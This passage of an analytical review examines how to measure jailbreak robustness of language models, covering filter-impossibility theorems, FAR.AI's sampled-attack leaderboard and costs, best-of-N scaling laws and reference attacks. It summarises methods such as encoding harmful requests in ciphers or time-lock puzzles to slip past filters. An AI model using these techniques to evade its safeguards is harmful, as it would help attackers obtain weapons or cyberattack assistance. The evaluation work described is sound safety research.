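Goldstein and colleagues offer a more general argument that attackers can't run out of prompts. A request has one meaning, or a few, but people can express it in infinitely many ways, including in codes that the model can read, and an attacker can try any of them. Even with only three suitable choices for each word, a 20-word request has about 3.5 billion versions.

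This is a good argument against defending a model with a list of forbidden prompts. It is much weaker as an argument that safeguards must fail, because a single rule can block infinitely many prompts. A classifier that recognised requests for ransomware in any wording would stop all 3.5 billion versions. Attackers' success depends on how many rewordings the model can read but the classifier can't recognise. Goldstein and colleagues found that this gap widens as models become more capable. When they sent 50 harmful requests in code to three sizes of Llama 3.1, the larger models were less safe, while the smallest often couldn't follow the code well enough to answer. Three models from one family are limited evidence, but the result suggests that $p$ can rise when a developer improves a model without changing its safeguards.

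Glukhov and colleagues try to prove that no filter on a model's output can work perfectly. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it. For any permitted reply and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden reply into the permitted one. A filter that sees only the reply can't detect whether the user has that code, so it has to treat the permitted reply as forbidden too, and must therefore allow everything or nothing.

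The proof is valid, but it relies on strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, and that attackers often don't know which replies a filter allows. Their theorem also doesn't cover filters on the input, where the user may have to describe the code. They argue separately that no program can judge the behaviour of every other program, but note that this doesn't strictly apply to computers with limited memory. A filter that reads the prompt and the reply together has more information than the one in the theorem.

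Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove a result about input filters. It relies on time-lock puzzles, which take little work to make but a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

by squaring a number $t$ times in a row, where $n$ is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can, even with many computers working at once.

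In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside such a puzzle, which looks like a string of random digits. A language model then writes an ordinary, innocent prompt, using those digits wherever it would normally choose words at random. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that has to decide faster than the puzzle can be solved can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. The result holds for any definition of harm.

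The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is much faster than the model and lets most innocent prompts through, and that the model is one Ball and colleagues specially construct. They argue that the speed difference is realistic because companies use small filters to save time and money. The constructed model is the weak point. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), described the model's behaviour as "contrived and deliberately pathological". In the later version, they reply that a filter imposed from outside should work for every model, including a badly behaved one, and that real models also show odd hidden behaviour.

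It also reports an experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. About 34% got past a filter called Llama Guard when written plainly, and between 66% and 88% did when written in simple codes. This supports the idea that attackers can hide a request in a form that takes a little computation to decode. But the test of codes measured only whether prompts passed the filter, and the only evidence that a current commercial model would then comply is two examples.

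The input-filter theorem proves that models exist for which fast filters fail. This is narrower than the report in Quanta Magazine (2025) that researchers had shown such filters to have gaps "that can always be exploited". Neither theorem gives how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak for a particular model, which is the number needed to set a brute-force threshold. Both theorems do give developers good reason not to claim that a filter stops everything.

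### Trying prompts on someone else's computer

A person who searches for an AES key needs two known blocks and their own computers, and nobody can see or interrupt the search. Someone who searches for a jailbreak in a commercial model has to send every attempt to the developer, who can close the account or retrain the classifiers during the search. The difficulty of the search therefore depends on how many accounts the attacker can open and how quickly the developer reacts. These constraints matter less for a model with published weights, which an attacker can test in private.

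A four-digit bank card PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer could list instantly. The PIN still protects the card because the bank blocks it after a few wrong guesses. A thief who gets three guesses has a 0.03% chance of finding the PIN. Similarly, a developer who monitors well could be safe against a search that would take little effort if nobody were watching, and the number of possible prompts would again be irrelevant.

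Searchers also can't reliably tell when a prompt has worked. Suppose they try plain requests like those in the table above, of which one in 100,000 works, and use a grader with the same 2.3% false-alarm rate as FAR.AI's. They would collect about 2,300 false successes for every real one, and would have to read them all to find it.

Finally, no developer claims that random strings of tokens are the best attack on its model. Rando and colleagues observe that automated methods for finding jailbreaks often do little better than random search, while human experts find the strongest attacks. If a system counted as broken whenever an attack beat random strings, every model would be broken on the day of its release, and RSA would have been too.

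### Three imaginary models

Suppose a developer builds a model that refuses every dangerous request unless the prompt begins with a secret password of 128 random bits, and claims that an outsider can do no better than guess. The cryptographer's definition applies exactly here, because there are $2^{128}$ possible passwords, only one is right, and anyone can calculate in advance how many guesses a search would take. If somebody gets ransomware from the model after 10,000 tries with a clever story and no password, they have beaten brute force by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{34}$, and the safeguard is broken.

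The definition fits this model because the password separates the people who should get help from everyone else. Ordinary safeguards have no such secret. They screen a stranger's request by its content, and many different requests can get past them. The definition also fits access limits, which reserve a less restricted model for vetted users who log in.

The same model shows how little random testing can reveal. Testers who sent a billion random passwords would have about a $3 \times 10^{-30}$ chance of finding the right one and would report no successes, but a criminal who had bought the password from an employee would get in on the first try. The 2025 version of the paper by Ball and colleagues includes a theorem about a similar case, in which the attacker and the AI model share a secret key. In that case, no efficient filter can tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones, provided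 that functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

Suppose a model accepts 200 tokens, and the developer doubles the limit to 400 while the model ignores everything after the first 200. The number of full-length prompts rises from $10^{1000}$ to $10^{2000}$, so the threshold for exhaustive search is $10^{1000}$ times higher, even though nothing else has changed. If half the bits of a cipher's key have no effect, an attacker can skip them, beat exhaustive search and declare the cipher broken. By that rule, someone could "break" the padded model just by noticing the padding, without obtaining a single harmful answer. Random search gives a more sensible result, because every prompt that worked before still works with any padding added, so the share $p$ and the average number of tries stay the same.

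The last imaginary model refuses everything. No prompt works, so random search never ends and no attack can beat it. The model is therefore unbroken under every version of the rule, but it is also useless. Cryptographers exclude this kind of answer by requiring that a cipher's rightful user can recover the original message, which rules out turning every message into zeros. Rando and colleagues warn that a test of a model's defences has to account for the model's usefulness, which is harder to measure. The theorem about input filters requires the filter to accept most innocent prompts. A claim about jailbreaks would need a similar condition, such as a limit on how many ordinary requests the safeguards may refuse. Anthropic's first prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and would have failed any reasonable limit.

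### Replacing the finite space with an agreed attack

A supporter of the brute-force rule can drop the requirement that the search space be finite and keep the rest of the rule. The collision search that NIST uses as a reference task already has an infinite search space, because a hash function accepts messages of any length. The work it takes depends only on the length of the fingerprint. Two random messages share a 256-bit fingerprint with probability $2^{-256}$ if the function behaves as it should. A searcher with $k$ messages can compare about $k^2/2$ pairs, and so should expect a match once $k$ reaches roughly $2^{128}$.

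On this view, everyone who tests AI models only has to agree on one simple attack that anybody can run. The average effort that attack requires becomes the baseline, and a safeguard is broken when another attack takes appreciably less. It would no longer matter that the number of possible prompts and rewordings is infinite.

This reply fully answers the objection about size. But the designers of a hash function can calculate the chance of a match from the length of the fingerprint, because they know how an ideal hash function would behave. Nobody has described an ideal language model from which to calculate the chance that a prompt works, so testers have to measure it for each model. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2019) compares research on attacks against machine learning to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical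 theory in the 1940s.

The reply also leaves several choices open. People would have to agree on how to draw the prompts, since the cost ranged from 50 cents to $10^{28}$ dollars under the three rules in the table. They would also need a list of harmful requests, a success test and a limit on refusals of harmless requests. They would have to decide whether to count tries, money or hours, whether the developer may ban accounts during the search, and how much better than the baseline an attack must be. A fourfold improvement was enough to count as a break of AES, but a fourfold difference between two measured success rates could come from the grader or from chance.

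Comparing an attack with a baseline can mislead when the baseline is weak. In tests by Timm and colleagues, random combination took about 16 tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert guidance cut this to about 1.3 tries for Grok and 2.2 for Gemini, beating random search by a factor of about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini. If safeguards counted as broken when an attack was 20 times better than random search, Gemini's would be broken and Grok's would not, even though Grok was easier to jailbreak by either method.

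Cryptographers have the same problem with a 40-bit cipher that nobody can attack faster than brute force, so they state the number of bits alongside the verdict. Testers of AI models could likewise publish how much effort the agreed attack takes against each model, whether or not another attack does better. That figure would mean little unless they first specified which attacks they draw from and the probability of drawing each one.

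## Random sampling from a stated set of attacks

Testers can sample attacks at random instead of searching exhaustively. They define a prompt distribution, which gives each attack in a stated set a probability. They then draw attacks from it, run each one against the model and estimate the share $p$ that pass the success test. They can report the result as $p$, as the average number of tries random search takes, $1/p$, or in bits, as $-\log_2 p$. Each extra bit doubles the average number of tries, so if one attack in 1,024 succeeds, the result is ten bits.

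FAR.AI based its AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, on a measurement of this kind.

### How FAR.AI drew its attacks

Timm and colleagues started with 67 techniques. They adapted most from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. They rarely copied a published prompt word for word, because they expected developers to have blocked the well-known ones.

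Each attack uses one of 23 core techniques, which carry the harmful request and could work alone. The other 44 techniques add to the prompt, change its form or follow up on the model's reply. Even if each attack changes the prompt's form at most once, the techniques combine in more than 100 million ways.

For the random test, the team drew 1,000 attacks, split about evenly among the core techniques, and chose the additions at random with equal probabilities. Because a core technique with few valid combinations gets about as many draws as one with many, the resulting $p$ is not quite the share of the 100 million combinations that work.

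The test set contained 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have taken 360,000 conversations per model, so the team screened the attacks first. They tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain if the model answered at least four. They then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that got answers to at least half. Finally, they ran these attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as universal in that domain if it reached the 75% threshold. The screening probably lost few universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on 80% of requests would pass the first stage about 99% of the time.

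All the attacks were static. Some included a follow-up message, but the team wrote it in advance and sent it regardless of the model's reply.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 draws | 95% range for $p$ | Average tries | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | about 16 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | about 56 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | below 0.3% | at least 333 | at least 8.4 |
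| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | below 0.3% | at least 333 | at least 8.4 |

The counts come from Timm and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them using standard formulas. The ranges for Grok and Gemini don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

FAR.AI also tested three older models. No universal jailbreak worked on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In the random test, fewer worked on xAI's Grok 4.3 than on its successor.

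### How much a zero can prove

An upper limit of 0.3% is enough to rank Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol above Gemini for this set of attacks, because Gemini's rate is probably at least 1.1%. The limit is too loose to rank the two against each other. One could have a $p$ of 0.2% and the other a $p$ of one in a million, and the most likely result for the first would still be only two successes in a thousand draws.

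Stronger guarantees quickly become expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a model has 20 bits against random draws, testers would need about 3.1 million draws without a successful attack. FAR.AI's published prices imply that it spent about $3.65 per draw on Grok, so the test would cost about $11 million at that rate.

The size of the set also limits the values the measure can take. If exactly one of 100 million equally likely attacks works, the model has 26.6 bits, the highest finite value possible for that set. If none works, $p$ is zero and the number of bits is infinite, even though an attack from outside the set might succeed on the first try.

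The overall ranking does not hold in every domain. In biology, the random draws produced no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. All four services blocked more than 80% of plainly worded biology requests before the model started to reply, whereas Grok's and Gemini's blocked none of the plain cyber requests. Filters probably explain some of this pattern, but they can't explain all of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked less than 3% of plain chemical requests and the model still resisted every attack in that domain. FAR.AI's grader also misses real jailbreaks most often in biology, so the lack of universal jailbreaks there is the weakest evidence of security in the test.

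### From counts to dollars

FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave a price of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These prices imply that it spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, or $3.65 and $5.00 per draw. The price of a universal jailbreak is the price of a draw multiplied by $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of draws that were universal jailbreaks.

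A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop there. Appendix B of the report by Timm and colleagues therefore gives a second estimate, for an attacker who tests each attack on a few requests, confirms the promising ones on many more, and stops at the first that holds up:

$$\text{cost} = \bar c \times \bigl[K_1 + \bar s\,(K - K_1)\bigr] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v w_v} \times R.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one query. The attacker uses $K_1 = 8$ queries on the quick screen, and a share $\bar s$ of attacks pass it. Each attack that passes gets $K = 103$ queries in total, which gives an 80% chance of recognising the better of two attacks that work 85% and 75% of the time. The number of attacks in the test is $n$, and $w_v$ is the estimated chance that attack $v$ passes both stages, so $n/\sum_v w_v$ takes the place of $1/p$.

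The last factor, $R$, raises the price when the working jailbreaks are near-copies of one another. This adjustment is debatable, because someone who draws attacks independently needs $1/p$ tries on average whether or not the working ones are similar. Near-copies make the estimate of $p$ less certain, but that is a reason to widen the range around the price, not to raise the price.

By the second estimate, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where neither model had a universal jailbreak. The two methods also differ on where Grok is weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* prices Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, the lowest of any domain, while the formula in Appendix B makes cyber the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains.

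When no attack works, $\sum_v w_v$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite price. Appendix B replaces the sum with 3, the largest number of successes that the sample could plausibly have missed by chance, and reports the result as a lower bound. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that bound is $14,200.

The report gives the same bound, $14,200, for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, with or without screening. But the formula uses each model's own price per query, so the bound should differ between models, and it should be much higher for an attacker who skips the screen. For Grok in biology, for example, 333 draws at $3.65 each would come to only about $1,200. It is therefore unclear how far the figure measures the individual models, and the safest reading is that $14,200 means no universal jailbreak was found.

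When the team varied its assumptions, the size of the quick screen had the largest effect. The prices below are medians over the five domains.

| Requests in the quick screen | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 | over $14,200 |
| 3 | $122 | $285 | over $14,000 |
| 8 (FAR.AI's choice) | $164 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 | over $14,200 |

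The cost of jailbreaking Grok changes more than sevenfold depending on how the attacker organises the work, but Grok is the cheapest to jailbreak in every row. It was still the cheapest when the team changed the 75% threshold and the strictness of the confirmation stage, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the costs.

FAR.AI's claim that prices vary "over a hundredfold" is based on figures from two different methods: $58 from the simple division and $14,200 from Appendix B. If both figures come from Appendix B, the median price for Grok is $164 and the gap is about 87-fold, though it could be larger because $14,200 is a lower bound. All the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they exclude other costs, such as labour.

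### Does expert skill measure "beating brute force"?

FAR.AI also ran 500 attacks that one experienced red-teamer had assembled from the same 67 techniques. The red-teamer had to use the core techniques about equally often but could choose what to combine with them, and left out additions that rarely help. On Grok, 77% of these attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%.

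If random drawing is the brute-force baseline, the ratio of an attack's success rate to that of random drawing could measure how far the attack beats brute force. The expert's ratio was about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini, calculated from FAR.AI's success rates because FAR.AI does not publish such a measure. In bits, the expert saved 3.6 on Grok and 4.7 on Gemini, compared with about two for the best attack on AES.

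A ratio of success rates has a maximum, because no expert can succeed more than 100% of the time. The expert's advantage could have been at most 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini. The maximum is lower for models that are weaker against random attacks.

Comparing odds avoids the ceiling. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which for the expert's attacks on Grok is 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. The expert's odds were about 50 times those of random drawing on Grok and 47 times on Gemini. The apparent difference between the models almost disappears, which suggests that the advantage mainly reflects the expert's skill with these 67 techniques and reveals little about either model's safeguards.

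Timm and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by comparing the expert's success rates with those of random search. The ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They infer that the expert exploited the same weak points as random search, only more efficiently.

The expert advantage is undefined for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because it is zero divided by zero. None of the expert's 500 attacks was a universal jailbreak for either model, which puts the expert's success rate below about 0.6%. A definition of "broken" that relied on the expert advantage therefore could not be applied to the two models with the strongest results.

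### Many random variations of one request

FAR.AI drew at random from different attack methods. An attacker can also use best-of-N jailbreaking, which means sending randomly altered versions of one request until the model answers one.

Models sometimes answer an unaltered request if it is sent repeatedly. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests to each model ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the requests at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

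Suppose each altered version of request $b$ has a chance $p_b$ of getting an answer. The share of $B$ requests that are still unanswered after $N$ tries each is, on average,

$$F(N) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(1-p_b)^N.$$

Each term shrinks exponentially, but the average shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests get answers early and the hard ones remain. By Biroli's account, Hughes and colleagues reported in 2024 that success follows a power law in the number of tries. In its simplest form this means

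$$F(N) \approx C\,N^{-\nu},$$

where $C$ and $\nu$ are constants that depend on the model. Every tenfold increase in tries then cuts the unanswered share by the same factor, $10^{\nu}$. If this held everywhere, testers could make 100 tries per request, estimate $\nu$ and calculate what 10,000 tries would achieve.

Extrapolation matters because attackers can make more tries than testers can. Testing 400 requests with 10,000 tries each requires generating and grading four million replies. An attacker may care about only one request, and a thousand attackers making 100 tries each make 100,000 tries in total.

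Biroli disputes that the exponent $\nu$ is fixed. He sent 10,000 random variations of each of 400 harmful requests to two small open models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries. Making ten times as many tries would leave 79% of the unanswered requests still unanswered if the exponent were 0.1, but only 1% if it were 2.

Because the exponent rises, a power law fitted to the first 100 tries predicts too many refusals later. A developer who relied on it would overestimate how strong the safeguards are. Biroli replaces it with a law that assumes the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and describes each AI model with five numbers. He fitted both laws to results from up to 100 variations and compared their predictions with the results at up to 10,000. Across three ways of grading the replies, his law's estimate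 of the unanswered share was typically off by a factor of 1.2 or less, while the power law's was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20.

Other researchers have reported that the unanswered share eventually starts to fall faster, and exponentially. Biroli thinks this is an artefact of short lists of requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the curve depends on that request alone, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When he used shorter lists, the exponential fall began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

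His evidence comes from small models without the classifiers that protect commercial systems. Most of his variations added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do. On one of the models, human reviewers agreed with his main grader on only 14% of the replies it marked as harmful, although the law fitted about as well with a stricter grader that they agreed with 79% of the time. The case against a fixed exponent looks fairly strong for these models. It is unclear whether the replacement law holds for a guarded commercial model, especially if the developer closes accounts during the search.

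Biroli's model also implies that which of two AI models looks safer can depend on the number of tries. Suppose every request to model A works on 1% of tries. For model B, half the requests work on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. After ten tries per request, an attacker has answers to about 10% of the requests from A and 33% from B, so A looks safer. After 1,000 tries, B looks safer, because the attacker has answers to nearly all the requests from A but only 82% from B. A single value of $p$ can't show this reversal, so testers need to report results at several numbers of tries.

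### Who chose the attacks?

The main objection to random sampling is that the result depends on who chose the set, and even the number of techniques is arbitrary. If FAR.AI added enough useless techniques to halve every success rate, each vulnerable model would gain one bit of measured security without any change to its safeguards. The ratio between the success rates on Grok and Gemini would stay the same, but adding techniques that work on only one of the two models would change it.

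The ranking stayed the same when expert selection replaced random selection, which is evidence that the comparison doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. But both selections used the same techniques, so the ranking might still change with different ones.

FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, including UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because searching against a live model for each of so many attacks would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that static attacks tend to stop making progress against the most robust models. The test is therefore least informative about the models that do best on it.

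GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks in July 2026, so by FAR.AI's measure its safeguards were unbroken. Before the model's launch, however, the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used software tools, and they didn't seem to make it less capable. This account of the institute's testing comes from *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's disclosures about the model by Penligent, a security vendor. Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* covers the same finding under a headline saying that the safeguards "keep breaking".

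The two results are compatible. OpenAI reports that it mitigated the specific jailbreaks the institute had found, so FAR.AI may have faced stronger safeguards a few weeks later. The institute's testers also had more access than an ordinary customer and could learn from each failure. But they succeeded in every round, which suggests that fixing particular jailbreaks left others to be found. FAR.AI's zero is not good evidence that experts would now need far longer.

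Similarly, the institute found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, but FAR.AI's later test found none. Davies, who works at the institute, says in his talk that his team has jailbroken every frontier model it has tested. Given that record, finding no universal jailbreaks through random sampling is probably stronger evidence that the set of attacks is limited than that no universal jailbreaks exist.

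A larger search would not answer the objection. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on one widely used type of chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But nobody can calculate a success probability from that figure without knowing which attacks the search could produce and how likely it was to produce each one.

### A standard that can only fail a model

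FAR.AI deals with the objection by drawing conclusions only when a model fails. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model should have reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered attack from the set reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. If a model fails, people can jailbreak it with accessible techniques that other developers already block using publicly described defences. A model that passes may still be insecure, because the set leaves out many attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard, while the test found no failure in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

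This definition of "broken" has an advantage over the brute-force rule because it separates current models from one another. It also doesn't require the set of attacks to be complete, because a universal jailbreak is a weakness no matter who chose the set, as long as the grader was right. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

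The term "easily discovered" still needs a number. Suppose one attack in 2,000 from the set is a universal jailbreak for some model, and the model passes a test if none of the attacks drawn is a universal jailbreak. It would pass a test with 1,000 draws about 61% of the time, but one with 10,000 draws less than 1% of the time. A regulator could settle this by fixing the largest acceptable $p$ in advance, along with the number of draws needed to check it.

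Developers may also tailor their safeguards to the test. FAR.AI gave them an unredacted report before publication, and Timm and colleagues expect that weaknesses this kind of testing finds easily will also be easy to patch. Users benefit from the patches, but if developers train against these 67 techniques, a zero in the next edition will be weaker evidence about attacks outside the set. Testers could withhold some techniques, but outsiders then couldn't check how those were chosen, and allowing such checks is much of the purpose of stating the set. FAR.AI compromises by publishing a redacted report and sharing the full one on request with governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

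In a later version, it also plans to add attacks that adapt to the target. Testers can't draw these from a list written in advance, because each attack develops during a conversation with a particular model. They would have to generate the attacks with a set procedure and run it the same way against every model.

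## Standard reference attacks and test cases with known answers

A reference attack is a fixed, published procedure that testers run in the same way against every model. They can use it as a baseline to judge a defence by how well it withstands the attack, or to judge another attack by whether it does better. People often confuse these two uses because both produce the same kind of number. If an attack succeeds on 2% of requests, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak, and testers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

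### Is the attack any good?

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends random search as a simple check on other attacks against image classifiers. Most of these attacks follow the gradient, which measures how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's error. Random search ignores the gradient and tries random changes of the permitted size. A gradient attack should do better because it uses more information. If random changes fool the classifier on images where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack could be improved, and its failure is poor evidence for the defence. The paper suggests trying a few hundred thousand random changes on a hundred or so images.

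Brute force plays the opposite role in cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken if an attack is faster than brute force. A researcher whose attack on a model does worse than brute force should conclude that the test is faulty, and still knows little about the defence. This check would have caught the faulty evaluation that Carlini fixed by changing one character, because its attack made the classifier more accurate and so did worse than random noise.

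*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier whose designers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. A standard set of attacks included a random search, which kept only the changes that helped the attack. This search lowered accuracy to 18.5%, more than ten percentage points below the result from the gradient attacks. When Croce and colleagues ran the random search 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then made their software print a warning whenever random search lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

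An attack that beats random search may still be weak, because random search misses rare failures. If neither finds any failures, the comparison can't show whether any exist.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing an attack on cases where they already know the right answer. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel by half its full range can turn any picture plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a classifier still does better than guessing under such an attack, the attack has a fault. The guidelines also advise researchers to try a new attack on defences that others have already broken, or on deliberately weakened models.

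### Cases that brute force has already solved

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They first tested two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. Each attack could choose up to 30 tokens of the prompt. ARCA made Vicuna produce toxic text at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%, which could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

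To find out which, the researchers built test cases they knew had a solution. They used GPT-2, an older model small enough to make brute force practical.

1. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put many different strings of tokens in front of each one, and recorded how GPT-2 continued. When there were too many possible strings to try them all, they drew a million at random.
2. They looked for pieces of text that GPT-2 nearly always continued in the same way, with rare exceptions. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost always "Obama". But if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably produce a closing bracket instead.
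3. They made the rare continuation the target, and set its probability at about one in a million.
4. They ran each attack on the case and counted a pass if it found any string that produced the target.

The attacker could choose 2 to 20 tokens, depending on the case. The researchers then made the task easier by allowing up to ten times as many.

| Tokens the attack could choose | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
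|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Brute force scores 100% because the researchers kept only cases it had solved, so the table doesn't show that it is the better method in general. But ARCA failed on nearly nine in ten of these cases even though each had a solution, so its failures on Vicuna were weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

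Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a weakness of this kind. They run an attack that finds such weaknesses 11.1% of the time, and it finds nothing. The chance that the weakness exists is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.889}{0.5 \times 0.889 + 0.5} \approx 47\%.$$

The failed attack has hardly changed the tester's estimate of the chance that the safeguards have such a weakness. If the attack normally found 95% of such weaknesses, the same failure would have cut that chance to about 5%.

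The test cases differ from real jailbreaks because their targets are harmless and GPT-2 had no safeguards. Carlini and colleagues also note that ARCA and GBDA largely succeed at the easier tasks their designers had in mind. But the researchers had a second reason to doubt that models such as Vicuna were robust. When they attacked models that accept both pictures and text by altering the picture instead of the words, they got toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too.

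Later work has largely supported the conjecture. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that adds a protective instruction to the prompt. A gradient attack got past it 96% of the time, and an attack that learned from trial and error 98% of the time. They still consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and describe existing automated attacks as slow, expensive and often worse than human experts. One well-known method sends a model 256,000 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens.

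Developers could build test cases with known solutions for today's safeguards. For example, they could restore an old classifier for which testers had already found a universal jailbreak, then check whether an automated attack also finds one. Repeating this with several old classifiers would give a rough estimate of how often the attack misses a jailbreak that exists. Without such an estimate, results like FAR.AI's zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are hard to interpret.

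### How AutoAttack became the yardstick for images

Once researchers trust an attack, they can use it to compare defences. Image researchers have used AutoAttack this way since 2020, when Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Croce and Hein worried that researchers who tested their own defences often chose poor attack settings and so overestimated how well those defences worked.

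AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to choose. Three of the attacks use gradients and the fourth is a random search. A classifier counts as wrong on an image if any of the four fools it. Using different attacks matters because each can fail badly on some defence. One classifier had 89% accuracy against one of the gradient attacks and 0% against another.

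Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers and compared the results with what the designers had reported. Accuracy under attack was lower than reported for all but one classifier, and more than ten points lower for 13. For the exception, it was 0.03 points higher, and the designers had used an attack that needed far more computation. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, and didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

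AutoAttack also made it possible to measure progress. The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and the attack may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. An influential defence from 2018 has 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best result in Croce and Hein's comparison was 59.5%, for a classifier from 2019, and the leader in 2021 reached 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best of 98 classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard now reaches 75.3%. That classifier labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attack still defeats it on about one in five of those images.

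The field would have seemed to be going backwards if judged by designers' own figures. One classifier from 2020 had a reported accuracy of 68.7% under attack, which would have put it ahead of the 2021 leader, but it scored 36.5% under AutoAttack. Progress since then has been real but slow. Bunzel's data include no CIFAR-10 classifier published after 2024, and it is unclear whether that reflects a lack of progress or a lack of submissions.

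Robust classifiers are also less accurate on images that haven't been attacked. The best classifiers without such defences get 99.5% of CIFAR-10 images right, and Bunzel found that the 98 robust ones average 12 points lower. Part of that gap exists because the robust classifiers often use weaker designs. Compared with ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design, they lose 7.6 points on average. A leaderboard that gave only accuracy under attack would not show this loss, much as a jailbreak test may not show how many harmless requests a model refuses.

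AutoAttack is reliable partly because RobustBench restricts which defences may enter. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that give attackers no usable gradient, behave randomly, or run their own optimisation before each answer. They found that such features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. They also invite outsiders to attack the listed classifiers in other ways, and publish both AutoAttack's figure and the lowest accuracy anyone has achieved. For the leader in 2021, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 66.58%, and the best reported attack reduced it to 66.56%.

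### Lists of known jailbreaks

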